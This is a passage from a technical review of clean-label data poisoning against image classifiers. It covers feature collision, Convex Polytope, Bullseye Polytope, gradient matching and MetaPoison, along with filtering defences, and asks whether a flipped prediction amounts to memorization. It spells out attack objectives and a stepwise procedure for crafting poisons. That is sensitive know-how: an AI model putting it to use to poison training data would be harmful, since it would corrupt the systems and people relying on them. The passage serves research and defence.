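An attacker who doesn't have the scanner's frozen layers can train substitute networks on similar data and make the poisons collide with the target in those networks' feature spaces. But a poison that is close to the target in one network's feature space may be far from it in another's. Zhu and colleagues therefore loosened the requirement in an attack they call Convex Polytope, where several poisons surround the target but none has to be close to it.

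The attack works because a linear classifier preserves weighted averages. If the target's feature vector is a weighted average of the poisons' feature vectors, with nonnegative weights c<sub>j</sub> that sum to 1, then its score is the same weighted average of their scores. So if every poison has a positive score, the target does too. In the worked example, the smuggler's bag is halfway between poisons at (−3, 2) and (1, 2). Each poison is 2 units from the bag, four times as far as the colliding poison was. Training on both gives classifier weights of (0.5, 1.25) and scores of 1 and 3 for the poisons, so the smuggler's bag scores 2.

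The set of all such averages is the poisons' convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Zhu and colleagues also proved the converse, that if the target is outside the hull, some linear classifier classifies every poison correctly but puts the target in a different class.

For k poisons and m substitute networks with feature functions h<sub>1</sub> to h<sub>m</sub>, the attacker minimizes

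½ Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖h<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>) − Σ<sub>j</sub> c<sub>ij</sub> h<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>j</sub>)‖² / ‖h<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>)‖²

Here x<sub>j</sub> is the j-th poison, and c<sub>ij</sub> is its share of the average in network i. The division stops networks with large feature values from dominating the sum. The attacker alternates between finding the best shares for the current poisons and taking one gradient step on the poisons, while limiting the change to each pixel.

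Zhu and colleagues expected this to transfer better because a hull covers more of the feature space than the small region around a single poison. The target can therefore shift somewhat in the unknown network's feature space and still be inside the hull, or close enough to it. They also found fewer visible traces of the target in these poisons than in those made by feature collision. When they made a picture of a hook collide with one of a fish, parts of the fish began to show in the hook.

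To test transfer, an attacker with 18 substitute networks tried to get 50 different frogs classified as ships, one at a time, in eight network designs. Each attempt put five poisoned ships among 500 training images, and only the last layer was retrained. Feature collision succeeded for at most half of the frogs in every design, while Convex Polytope succeeded for nearly half or more in most designs.

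Convex Polytope almost always failed when every layer was retrained, because the networks learned to separate the poisoned ships from the frogs. When the attacker surrounded the target in the feature spaces of several layers at once, the success rate exceeded 60% in all four designs the attacker had used as substitutes. GoogLeNet, which differed most from those designs, remained hard to attack.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that Convex Polytope's objective gives no further improvement to the poisons once the target is just inside the hull. A target near the edge can easily fall outside it in another network. Their attack fixes every share at 1/k, which pulls the target towards the poisons' average position. To check whether centring the target mattered, and not just fixing the shares, they compared equal shares with several sets of fixed, unequal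 ones. More even shares generally gave higher success rates, especially in unfamiliar network designs. Fixing the shares also removed the slowest part of the computation, cutting a full run from 1,002 minutes to 47. The same averaging also works for the target, using several photographs of one object instead of a single image.

When only the last layer was retrained, Bullseye Polytope did modestly better than Convex Polytope, succeeding in 42.5% of attacks compared with 37.25% with five poisons and a shortened run. When all the layers were retrained, its average advantage was about 18 percentage points. But both methods succeeded only 20–25% of the time when the substitute networks shared no training images with the attacked network.

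In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the attacks transferred less well. The attacker had just one network, and only the last layer was retrained. When the victim used that same network, Convex Polytope succeeded in 33% of trials and Bullseye Polytope in 85%. On two other designs, their rates were 7% and 8.5% respectively, hardly better than feature collision's 7%. Surrounding the target seems to help against an unknown network mainly when the attacker has many similar substitute networks.

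Aghakhani and colleagues also found that attacks failed mainly because the training data contained correctly labelled images of the target's own class close to the target. In the worked example with the single poison at (−1, 2.5), adding a correctly labelled dangerous bag at (−1, 1.7) changes the weights to (5.25, 2.5), and the smuggler's bag scores −0.25. The scanner has fitted the poison, but it stops the smuggler's bag, which is closer to the dangerous bag than to the poison. In their experiments, allowing larger pixel changes did little to overcome such neighbours, but using more poisons raised the success rate from 28% with three to 57.75% with ten.

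### How the neighbours reveal the poisons

A poison that works by being close to its target in feature space is surrounded mostly by images of the target's class. The altered ship's neighbours, for example, are mostly frogs. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses this to filter out poisons. For each training image, the filter finds the k nearest images in feature space and discards the image if its label is not the most common one among them.

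The defender doesn't know how many poisons there are, but k should be more than twice that number. With five poisons and k = 11, at most four of a poison's neighbours can be other poisons, and the remaining seven or more will usually be images of the target's class. Peri and colleagues removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and all 510 Convex Polytope poisons, and none of the attacks succeeded. The filter also discarded 0.6% of the clean images in the first test and 4.3% in the second.

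As a control, deleting about 10% of the training data at random stopped 33% of the Convex Polytope attacks, each of which used five poisons. The chance of losing at least one poison out of five is about 41%, so many of these attacks probably failed after losing just one or two. Random deletion stopped only two of the 16 feature-collision attacks, which used 50 poisons each. Attacks with few poisons seem to depend much more on each one than attacks with many do.

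The filter can also fail when the poisons outnumber the clean images of the target's class, because the poisons can then win the vote. It has a similar problem with a target from outside all the trained classes, which has no large cluster of its own class around it. Aghakhani and colleagues used 25 poisons to get pictures of flowers classified as ships by a network that had no flower class. With the filter set to k = 50, 66% of these attacks still succeeded, whereas the same setting stopped every attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 target.

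Han and colleagues found that the filter can work even when it misses most of the poisons. With 500 Bullseye Polytope poisons and a limit of 8 steps per pixel, it caught about 65 on average, yet the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 20%. Perhaps only the poisons that had reached the target's surroundings had much effect, and the filter catches those. Or the attack may fail after losing any modest share of its poisons. Meta-Sift, a filter that doesn't use this neighbour vote, removed about 70 poisons from the same attack and reduced its success rate to 25%.

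## Gradient matching: how many small changes imitate a mislabelled example

Feature collision usually fails on deep networks trained from scratch, because the attacker has no fixed feature space to aim at. In gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in *Witches' Brew*, the attacker instead alters hundreds of correctly labelled images so that a training step on them moves the network's parameters in roughly the same direction as a step on the target image with the label the attacker wants.

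### The attacker's two-level problem

Suppose the smuggler can alter P of the scanner's N training images. He adds a change Δ<sub>i</sub> to image i, moving no pixel by more than ε steps, and Δ<sub>i</sub> is zero for every image he doesn't control. He wants the changes that solve

min<sub>Δ</sub> ℓ(x<sub>t</sub>, y<sub>adv</sub>; θ(Δ)), where θ(Δ) = argmin<sub>θ</sub> (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> ℓ(x<sub>i</sub> + Δ<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>; θ)

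Here ℓ(x, y; θ) is the loss on image x for label y. The first expression is the attacker's goal, a low loss on the target for the label "safe" after training. The second is ordinary training, which the developers carry out without knowing about the target. Researchers call this a bilevel problem because the attacker has to solve a training problem to evaluate each set of changes.

To solve it by gradient descent, the attacker would need to know how changing one pixel of a poison affects the final loss on the target. Changing the pixel alters the first training step that uses the poison, which alters the parameters at the start of the next step, and so on until training ends. Training on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes in batches of 125 images takes 80,000 steps. The attacker would have to trace the effect through all of them, and repeat this after every adjustment to the poisons. Huang, Geiping and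 colleagues (2020) recount in *MetaPoison* that researchers had managed this for simple models by 2017 but not for deep networks.

Even an exact solution would be tuned to one training run. The same poisons may fail in the next run, because the developers start each run from random parameters and shuffle their data.

Huang and colleagues approximated the problem by simulating only two training steps at a time. Their program takes two steps with the current poisons, computes the target's loss for the adversarial label, and works back through them to adjust the poisons' pixels. It does this on 24 networks at different stages of training and restarts each network from new random values when its training ends. Poisons made with a single network were ineffective.

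Two steps had a small effect. In one test, the poisons reduced a measure of the adversarial loss from about 9 to about 4, but the target changes class only when it falls below 0. Networks trained on the poisons from start to finish still often misclassified the target, because the small effect recurred in every pass through the data. With a 1% budget, MetaPoison succeeded in 40–90% of attempts on networks trained from scratch, while feature collision never succeeded in the same setting.

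MetaPoison's main drawback was the amount of computation it needed. Geiping and colleagues calculated that one attack takes as much as almost 9,000 passes through the training data.

### Matching the direction of a step

If the smuggler could add the scan of his own bag to the training set with the label "safe", each step on it would lower the loss he cares about. The gradient for that step is g<sub>t</sub> = ∇<sub>θ</sub> ℓ(x<sub>t</sub>, y<sub>adv</sub>; θ). A clean-label attacker can't add the scan, but he can try to get the same gradient from other images. Let g<sub>p</sub> be the sum of the poisons' gradients, each computed with the poison's correct label:

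g<sub>p</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> ∇<sub>θ</sub> ℓ(x<sub>i</sub> + Δ<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>; θ)

Ideally, the average poison gradient would equal g<sub>t</sub> throughout training. Geiping and colleagues considered this infeasible because the lengths of gradients vary so much during training, so they matched only the direction. Their attacker minimizes

B(Δ, θ) = 1 − (g<sub>t</sub> · g<sub>p</sub>) / (‖g<sub>t</sub>‖ ‖g<sub>p</sub>‖)

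The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, so B is 0 for a perfect match. The inner product in the numerator also determines, to a first approximation, how much a small training step on one example changes the loss on another.

A network with two parameters shows why many weak poisons can together have the effect of one strong one. Suppose the target's gradient g<sub>t</sub> is (1, 0), one poison's gradient is (1, 2) and another's is (1, −2). Each poison's gradient is about 63 degrees from the target's, a cosine similarity of 0.45. Their sum is (2, 0), which matches the target's direction exactly because the second components cancel. Only the sum has to match, so no single poison needs to resemble the target.

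The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker takes a network already trained on clean data, which can be one that he has downloaded, and keeps its parameters fixed.
2. He picks P training images from the adversarial class and adds a random change, within the limit ε, to each.
3. His program randomly shifts and crops each poison, sometimes mirrors it, and computes B.
4. It moves the pixels one step in the direction that lowers B and trims any change that exceeds ε.
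5. After 250 rounds of steps 3 and 4, it starts again from new random changes. The attacker keeps the best result from eight such starts.

The gradients cover the parameters of every layer, whereas feature collision uses only the features that reach the last one. The attacker also needs only the training images he alters, which makes the attack fast. Poisoning ImageNet took less than four hours on one graphics processor, and Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days.

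The attack works far more often when its optimization includes the random shifts and crops that developers commonly apply to their training images. On CIFAR-10, including them raised the success rate from 32.5% to 91.25%. The rate fell to 40% when the optimization ran for 50 rounds instead of 250, and to 61.25% when it matched the gradients' lengths as well as their direction.

### Why alignment has to last

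Geiping and colleagues proved a proposition about when ordinary training on poisoned data also lowers the adversarial loss. Write L<sub>adv</sub> for the target's loss for the adversarial label, L for the average loss over the whole poisoned training set, and γ<sub>k</sub> for the angle between their gradients at training step k. Let C limit how quickly the gradient of L<sub>adv</sub> can change as the parameters move. Step k lowers L<sub>adv</sub> if its size α<sub>k</sub> satisfies

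α<sub>k</sub> C < β cos γ<sub>k</sub> ‖∇L<sub>adv</sub>(θ<sub>k</sub>)‖ / ‖∇L(θ<sub>k</sub>)‖

for some fixed β below 1. (The statement in the main text of *Witches' Brew* has the ratio of lengths upside down; the proof in the appendix has it this way round.)

A step less than 90 degrees away from the direction of steepest descent still lowers the adversarial loss, provided it is short enough. The closer the angle is to 90 degrees, the shorter the step must be. If the cosine of the angle also stays above some fixed positive number from a certain step onwards, the gradient of L<sub>adv</sub> shrinks to zero, so training settles where the adversarial loss is flat, although the developers never tried to reduce it. A flat point isn't necessarily a low one, so the proposition doesn't guarantee that the target ends up with the adversarial label.

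The strongest assumption in gradient matching is that the gradients stay aligned throughout the developers' training. The attacker aligns them only at the parameters of his own trained network, but the developers' network starts from random values and passes through tens of thousands of other parameter settings that he never sees.

The attack also differs from the proposition because the attacker aligns the target's gradient with the gradient of the poisons alone, while the proposition concerns the gradient of the whole training set. With a 1% budget, 99% of that set is clean, and a batch of 128 images contains about one poison.

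Geiping and colleagues tested whether the alignment lasted by measuring it while training ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on clean and on poisoned data. Early in training, the cosine was positive for both. On clean data it then became negative, because learning to classify images correctly makes the network less likely to give the target a wrong label. On poisoned data the average for each pass through the data stayed positive to the end. The assumption can therefore hold in a real training run, but the proposition doesn't explain why poisons made at one set of parameters keep working at others.

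### What the best poison would be without a limit

A limiting case in the paper's appendix partly explains this. If the attacker has a single poison and can change its pixels without limit, he can turn it into an exact copy of the target. The poison keeps the label of the adversarial class, so its gradient equals g<sub>t</sub> at every setting of the parameters. B is therefore zero and the gradients stay aligned throughout training, however the developers initialize their network.

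The training set then contains the smuggler's own bag, labelled "safe". This is the mislabelled target, the reference case for a memorized exception. Geiping and colleagues add that an optimizer can find this solution, since they had recovered images from gradients in separate work on privacy by minimizing the same type of objective.

If each pixel can change by at most 8 or 16 steps, the attacker can't turn a picture of a harmless bag into a picture of the smuggler's bag. The attacker instead makes small changes to many pictures, so that training on them together approximates the effect of training on a mislabelled example that isn't in the data. Larger limits allow a closer approximation, which probably helps the poisons work at parameters the attacker never saw.

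If the mislabelled scan is in the training set, training continues to reduce its loss until the network fits it. With gradient matching, the network trains on the poisons instead, and once it fits them, their gradients shrink and their effect on the target fades, whether or not the target has changed class.

### Success rates in 2020 and since

Geiping and colleagues compared gradient matching with the objectives of feature collision and Bullseye Polytope by running each in the same program. They attacked networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with a poisoning budget of 1%.

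| Network | Limit per pixel | Gradient matching | Bullseye Polytope | Feature collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small six-layer network | 32 steps | 86.25% | 78.75% | 52.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 16 steps | 90% | 3.75% | 1.25% |

All three objectives worked at least half the time on the small network, but only gradient matching did on ResNet-18. Geiping and colleagues attribute the difference to depth, but the attacks on the small network were also allowed to change each pixel by twice as much, which helps any of these attacks. The full MetaPoison method succeeded 42.5% of the time on ResNet-18.

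Gradient matching did worse in the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, which uses a limit of 8 steps. Poisons made with one ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of trials against new networks of that design, 36% against MobileNet-V2 and 8% against VGG11, an older and quite different design. Making the poisons with six networks, two of each design, raised the rate on VGG11 to 35%.

On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.05% and a limit of 8 steps, the attack got newly trained ResNet-18 networks to give the adversarial label to eight of ten targets (80%). Geiping and colleagues trained one network for each target. They describe their method as the first poisoning method to cause targeted misclassification in modern networks trained from scratch on the full dataset.

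They also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a network without revealing its design. With 0.1% of the images poisoned and a limit of 32 steps, the adversarial label was the top prediction in one of five runs and among the top five in all of them.

Later CIFAR-10 experiments confirmed the high success rates. Han and colleagues ran 20 undefended trials at each limit and measured 75% success at 8 steps, 95% at 16 and 100% at 22. They followed the same benchmark, yet their 75% is well above the 45% from 2020. Twenty trials give only a rough estimate, but the gap is larger than chance would usually produce, so the choice of targets or some training detail probably matters too.

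Xu and colleagues also found gradient matching effective on average, though for photographs of planes its success rate ranged from 47% on the hardest targets to 94% on the easiest. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, they used only 50 poisons per attack. Average success exceeded 50% in five of the six combinations of targets and adversarial label they tried.

### Where the poisons lie in feature space

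Geiping and colleagues measured how far gradient-matching poisons lay from the target and from the centre of their own class in a trained network's feature space. The distances were much like those of clean images from that class, whereas feature collision would have gathered the poisons around the target.

A filter that looks for unusual images therefore had little to detect. In a test with 2,000 poisons, Geiping and colleagues used such a filter to discard 500 images. On average it caught 248 poisons, while discarding images at random would have caught 200. They concluded that such filters are close to random guessing.

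That conclusion holds for some filters but not others. Han and colleagues found that Deep k-NN's neighbour vote caught an average of 19 to 56 of 500 gradient-matching poisons, as expected if the poisons don't collide with the target. Their own detector, SAGE, caught more than 480 of the 500 at every limit they tried, but also discarded roughly 330 to 420 clean images.

SAGE needs two known poisons and 20 images that an expert has verified as clean. It uses a network trained on CIFAR-100 to compare the training images with these examples, and flags those that look more like the known poisons than the clean ones. The poisons apparently share a recognizable trace, even though they don't lie near the target.

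Evidence from MetaPoison suggests that poisons can also share features with the target without colliding with it. Huang and colleagues trained a network from scratch on poisoned pictures of dogs, with a bird as the target, and plotted the features at each layer. In the early layers, the poisons lay among the birds. They moved to the dogs only in the last layer, and the target moved with them. Huang and colleagues infer that the poisons had taken on enough of the target's features to stop the network from separating them. It is unclear whether gradient matching leaves the same pattern in the early layers, because Geiping and colleagues measured distances only in the final feature space.

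### What happens when poisons go missing

An attacker who posts poisoned pictures online can't be sure that developers will collect all of them. To test how much this matters, Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet and then removed a random part of the data, both clean and poisoned images, before training. The attack succeeded in all five runs when they removed half the data and in three of five (60%) when they removed 70%. In a harder version, where the attacker's own network had also trained on only part of the data, the rates were 80% and 60%, respectively.

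Five runs are few, but they make it unlikely that the attack depended on one particular poison. If it had, each run would have had a 50% chance of losing that poison, and the chance of all five succeeding would have been about 3%. The same calculation applies to a smuggler who adds a single mislabelled scan of his bag.

Clean and poisoned images were removed in equal proportion, so the poisons' share of the data stayed about the same. The experiment therefore doesn't show that half the poisons could overcome all the clean data. Xu and colleagues varied the number of poisons on CIFAR-10 while keeping the size of the training set fixed, and found that the number clearly matters, even if no particular poison does. For dog images that clean networks classify correctly throughout most of training, the success rate was 96% with 500 poisons, 74% with 250 and 26% with 50.

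MetaPoison's poisons were also interchangeable. Huang and colleagues compared 500 poisons made as a set with 500 drawn at random from a set of 5,000, using the same original dog pictures for both. The random draw did better, whereas it should have done worse if the poisons had depended on one another. They suggest that the optimizer finds good solutions more easily when it has more images to adjust.

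One later result seems to contradict this. When Han and colleagues applied Deep k-NN at a limit of 8 steps, the filter removed only about 19 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10%. The network's accuracy on ordinary test images also fell, from 94.9% to 89.7%, although the filter discarded only about 205 of the 50,000 training images. Removing so few images could hardly lower accuracy by five percentage points. The filtered runs probably differed from the unfiltered ones in some other way, which may also explain much of the attack's failure.

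Because the attack spreads its effect over many images, it is hard to stop by limiting what each image contributes. Geiping and colleagues tried a defence based on differential privacy, a family of methods that restrict how much any one training example can affect the result. They capped the length of each batch's gradient and added random noise. Noise strong enough to push the attack's success rate below 15% also lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A strict cap on each image's gradient might do better instead.

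Removing one poison should change little, so on the dependence test gradient matching resembles the sticker rule more than the mislabelled scan. But the poisons together imitate the gradient of a single mislabelled image, with each supplying a small part. As with a duplicated scan, the low influence of each poison doesn't show that the network has learned anything more general than the label of one bag.

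## Is a single flipped prediction a memorized exception?

The case for describing instance poisoning as a memorized exception rests on four claims:

1. The attack changes the prediction on only one input.
2. An attacker who wants to change several predictions must pay for each one separately.
3. Unusual inputs are the easiest to change.
4. The network has stored the target with the wrong label.

Experiments with unrelated targets support the claim that each target needs its own poisoned examples, and experiments partly support the claim about unusual inputs. But the predictions for other pictures of the same object can change along with the target's, and a network cannot have memorized a picture that was never in its training set.

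### How many other inputs change

To argue that poisoning changes the prediction for only one input, researchers usually show that overall accuracy stays almost the same. Geiping and colleagues compared clean and poisoned networks in seven versions of gradient matching. The clean networks were about 92.2% accurate, and the poisoned networks ranged from 0.04 percentage points higher to 0.24 lower. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the typical loss of 0.1 points means about ten fewer images classified correctly.

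These figures are net changes. If poisoning spoiled 30 predictions and corrected 20 others, accuracy would also fall by only 0.1 points.

A more serious problem is that a test set contains few pictures close to the target. Suppose poisoning made the scanner pass every scan of the smuggler's bag, from any angle. If the test set contained no scans of that bag, accuracy would not change. A small loss of accuracy therefore shows that the exception affects few ordinary inputs, but not that it affects only the target.

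The two-feature scanner from the worked example on feature collision has this problem. After poisoning, a bag with features (a, b) passes if 0.5a + 0.6b is positive. The smuggler's bag at (−1, 2) now passes, but so does any other bag whose first feature is −1 and whose second is above about 0.83. The clean scanner stopped all of them. Accuracy hardly changes, because the second feature is zero for nearly every real bag.

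Real networks also change their predictions on more than one input. A network's class probabilities vary continuously with the pixel values, so an image close enough to the target gets the same label. Whether the flip is a memorized exception depends on how far from the target the change extends, which few studies have measured directly. In the mirrored-target test by Schwarzschild and colleagues, feature collision rarely worked, so the exception was narrow.

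Aghakhani and colleagues found a wider effect with Bullseye Polytope, the attack that centres the target among the poisons in feature space. They used photographs of 20 rotating cars, with roughly 100 photographs per car taken 3 to 4 degrees apart. They kept the 14 cars that their networks classified with over 90% accuracy and tried to get each one classified as a frog. Each attack used five poisons and targeted between one and ten evenly spaced photographs of the car. They then tested the poisoned networks on photographs of the same car that the attack had not used.

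With only the last layer retrained, poisons made from five photographs of a car changed the prediction on 49.56% of unseen photographs of the same car. Poisons made from a single photograph still changed the prediction on about a third, so an attack aimed at one photograph also worked on many others. For a rough comparison, a shortened run of the same attack on photographs of frogs changed the prediction on the target itself in 42.5% of attempts.

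When the attacker uses five photographs spaced 72 degrees apart, every unseen photograph is within 36 degrees of one of them. With a single photograph, the difference can be up to 180 degrees. Aghakhani and colleagues averaged over all the unseen angles, so their results don't show how quickly the effect fades as the car turns. They also shrank the photographs to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images, which removes much of the difference between neighbouring angles.

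When developers retrain the whole network, feature collision relies on blending a faint copy of the target into every poison. That copy has only one orientation, which may be why the mirror test found a narrower exception. The car experiment used frozen layers, which may already give different views of one car similar features.

Another experiment by Aghakhani and colleagues suggests that the predictions for some other images change too. When they limited the change to each pixel to 1% of its full range, the attack succeeded 4.5% of the time, and the networks scored 92.01% on ordinary test images. With a limit of 10%, the attack succeeded 42.5% of the time, and accuracy was 91.76%. That is 25 more errors per 10,000 images, which could be near the target or scattered along the decision boundary. The networks had only 500 images for retraining, so five poisons may have had more side effects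 than they would in a larger training set.

### The price of a second target

Geiping and colleagues tested whether one set of poisons could change several predictions at once. They drew the targets at random from a single class, so the pictures had little in common beyond their class. They then optimized the poisons for all the targets together. The success rate in the table is the average share of targets that received the adversarial label.

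| Targets | Poison budget | Budget per target | Success rate | Average number of targets changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 90% | 0.9 |
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 95% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.5% | 65% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.25% | 36% | 1.45 |
| 4 | 4% | 1% | 65% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 6% | 1.5% | 46% | 1.85 |
| 5 | 5% | 1% | 44% | 2.2 |
| 6 | 6% | 1% | 31% | 1.85 |
| 8 | 4% | 0.5% | 26% | 2.05 |
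| 16 | 4% | 0.25% | 18% | 2.9 |

With the poison budget fixed at 4%, the success rate fell from 95% for one target to 18% for sixteen. If the poisons had taught the network a rule that covered all the targets, adding targets would not have lowered the success rate. The attacker needs more poisons for each additional input, as the memorization account predicts.

But the amount of poison needed per target isn't constant. If the exceptions were independent, a budget of 1% per target should change each one about 90% of the time. The actual rate was 65% for four targets, 44% for five and 31% for six, so the targets seem to interfere with one another.

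One likely reason is that the attacker adds the targets' gradients together and aligns the poisons with the sum. If T gradients have the same length and are all at right angles, the cosine between any one of them and their sum is 1/√T. That is 0.5 for four targets and 0.25 for sixteen, so poisons perfectly aligned with the sum would still be poorly aligned with each target's gradient.

The number of available images may also matter. All the poisons come from the adversarial class, which has 5,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and a 6% budget alters 3,000 of them. Attacks on four targets did worse with a 6% budget than with 4%. Geiping and colleagues usually ran only ten random cases per setting, though, so chance may explain part of the difference.

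Both reasons concern how hard the poisons are to make, not how a network stores exceptions. An attacker who controlled the labels could flip the predictions on sixteen targets by adding sixteen mislabelled images, because deep networks can fit arbitrary labels.

Related targets also need fewer poisons per target than unrelated ones. In the car experiment, the attacker used five poisons to target either one photograph or five, and targeting five changed more predictions. That fits exemplar-based generalization, in which a label spreads to inputs that resemble a stored example. Geiping and colleagues' attacker may have needed additional poisons for each target partly because the targets were so different.

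### Which targets change most easily

Feldman argues that networks memorize the labels of rare examples because those labels can't be inferred from other examples. If so, a rare test image should be easy to attack, because a few poisons can outweigh the few clean images that support its correct label. This would explain why Bullseye Polytope fails mainly when correctly labelled images of the target's class lie close to the target.

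Shafahi and colleagues attacked the 50 airplanes that their network had classified correctly with the lowest confidence. With 50 poisoned frogs per attack, they succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 53% for 30 randomly chosen airplanes. The difference is in the predicted direction, but with so few attacks it could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues ran a much larger test, which they revised in September 2026. They trained 100 clean networks on CIFAR-10 for 40 passes each and recorded the predictions for every test image after every pass. An image's consistency score is the share of those 4,000 predictions that are correct:

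EPA = (1/MN) Σ<sub>m</sub> Σ<sub>n</sub> 1{f<sub>m,n</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>) = y<sub>t</sub>}

Here M is the number of networks, N is the number of passes, and y<sub>t</sub> is the target's correct label. The term 1{…} equals 1 if network m's prediction after pass n is correct and 0 otherwise. The score, EPA, stands for ergodic prediction accuracy.

They selected the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images in each of the ten classes. They then used gradient matching to attack every image with each of the nine wrong labels, and tested each attack on eight new networks, for a total of 72,000 trials. For planes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-scoring images and 93.83% of the time on the low-scoring ones. Their earlier average of 78.94% on 100 planes doesn't show this difference.

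Three photographs of cars show the same trend. Clean networks classified one car correctly 99.9% of the time, and attacks on it succeeded 22% of the time. Attacks succeeded 90% of the time on a car the networks classified correctly 68% of the time, and 99% of the time on one they classified correctly 3% of the time.

The last car was already misclassified almost every time, so the attacker had hardly any correct predictions to change. Some attacks on such images may have succeeded without the poisons. Xu and colleagues removed these cases only in a later part of their analysis, discarding 1,135 of 9,000 pairs of image and adversarial label because the clean model already predicted that label.

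These cases can't explain the gap. A clean network gives an image only one label, so on average at most one in nine attacks on that image could succeed without poisoning. Even if one in nine did so for every low-scoring plane, the other eight would have to succeed about 93% of the time to produce the average of 93.83%.

Two further comparisons reduce or remove the problem. In attacks that tried to get planes classified as birds, Xu and colleagues chose lower-scoring planes that the fully trained network labeled correctly with over 98% confidence. The attack succeeded on these planes 90.5% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the highest-scoring planes. In attacks on a retrained last layer, they used only targets that all 100 clean networks classified correctly at the end of training. Feature collision succeeded on 28.4% of the low-scoring targets and 1.2% of the high-scoring ones. Bullseye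 Polytope succeeded on 94.7% of the low-scoring targets and 49.8% of the high-scoring ones.

Unusual CIFAR-10 images therefore seem easier to attack, but the score predicts little about ordinary ones. In a random sample of 200 planes, the correlation between the score and gradient matching's success rate was −0.144, which is only just distinguishable from chance. A linear relationship with the score accounts for roughly 2% of the variation between planes. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.511, which accounts for about 26%.

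The contrast between the groups was much larger partly because Xu and colleagues compared the top and bottom 5% of each class. The relationship may also be far from linear. The car with a score of 68% was nearly as easy to attack as the one with 3%. On VGG-13, another network design, with "bird" as the adversarial label, gradient matching succeeded against 22% of the high-scoring targets, 78% of those in the middle and 100% of the low-scoring ones. Many images seem easy to attack, while the most consistently classified ones are much harder, a pattern that a correlation would partly miss.

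The pattern disappeared on Tiny ImageNet. Gradient matching succeeded most often on images with middling scores, at 84% and 94% for the two adversarial labels, and least often on those with the lowest scores, at 25% and 53%. Xu and colleagues think 500 images per class were too few for the networks to produce a stable score. Another possibility is that, with 200 classes, an unusual image may get many different wrong labels, so an attacker could easily cause an error but not easily choose which one.

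The groups in that test were probably small too. All the reported success rates are multiples of 1/32, within rounding, which suggests that each group had four images, each tested on eight networks. The same is true of the VGG-13 results.

Even on CIFAR-10, memorization isn't the only explanation. An unusual image may lie near the network's boundary, so that a small change in the parameters moves it into another class. Xu and colleagues measured this with a poisoning distance, the smallest gradient step that makes a clean network give the target the adversarial label:

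δ = min{η > 0 : f(x<sub>t</sub>; θ<sub>c</sub> − ηg) = y<sub>adv</sub>}

Here θ<sub>c</sub> is the clean network's parameters, g is the gradient of the target's loss with the adversarial label, and η is the step size. For each class, Xu and colleagues compared the adversarial labels with the highest and lowest success rates. The easier label had the shorter average distance in eight of the ten classes, all but cats and horses. For ships, the average distance was 0.085 for a label that succeeded 93% of the time and 0.119 for one that succeeded 67% of the time. A ship's distance from each class can explain why some wrong labels are easier to induce than others, which can't be explained by how unusual the ship is.

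*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) offers a more general reason why unusual inputs may be vulnerable. The conjecture is that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to predict an input accurately, a training set of N examples can withstand only a number of poisons proportional to N/n, even with the best possible learner.

A voting scheme shows where the ratio comes from. Developers could divide 50,000 images into separate groups of n, train one network on each group and let the networks vote. Each poison can spoil only its own group's vote. If a network needs 500 examples to classify an ordinary bag correctly, there are 100 groups, and the correct label still wins against 49 poisons. An unusual bag that needs 5,000 examples leaves ten groups, so the correct label is safe against only four poisons.

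Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture only in particular cases. The conjecture also depends on how much data a prediction requires, regardless of whether the network uses a rule or stored examples. Evidence that unusual inputs are easier to attack is therefore consistent with memorization but does not confirm it.

For typical targets, extra poisons seem to help little beyond a certain point. In a test with ten images from each end of the scale, gradient matching with 50 poisons succeeded 70% of the time on the lowest-scoring images. It needed 750 poisons to reach the same rate on the highest-scoring images, and with 1,000 to 2,500 poisons it succeeded only 71% to 78% of the time. The limit for such targets may be how well small changes to correctly labelled images can imitate a mislabelled one.

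### A target the network never trained on

In a clean-label attack, the target is never in the training set, so the network cannot have memorized it in Feldman's sense. The poisons only influence the network's prediction on the target.

A defender of the memorization account could reply that the network memorizes the poisons and therefore gives the target their label. That describes the two-feature scanner well.

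But a target doesn't always get the poisons' label. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer with one poison, the network fitted the poison without changing its prediction on the target. In Aghakhani and colleagues' attacks with five poisons, the networks classified the poisons as labeled 84.45% of the time, but gave the target that label only 42.5% of the time. With the 1% pixel limit, the networks fitted 96% of the poisons, but the attack almost never worked.

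A network can also fit a poison without memorizing it. A barely altered picture of a ship has nearly the same features as the original, so a network would probably label it correctly without training on it, and its memorization score would be close to zero. The reply holds only if the network would misclassify the poisons without training on them.

In feature collision, the poisons are memorized exceptions. In gradient matching, this is uncertain, because the poisons lie among clean images of their own class in feature space. Geiping and colleagues measured those positions in a network that had already trained on the poisons, so the positions don't show how a network would classify the poisons without training on them. None of these experiments ran a direct test, which would train networks with and without particular poisons and compare their predictions on both the poisons and the target.

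The 2026 defence SAGE might seem to support the reply, since it stops attacks by removing training images that resemble known poisons. Han and colleagues train its comparison network to predict an image's class from a weighted average of other images' labels, with more weight on more similar images. To search a suspect training set, SAGE applies the same average to the few images that an expert has checked:

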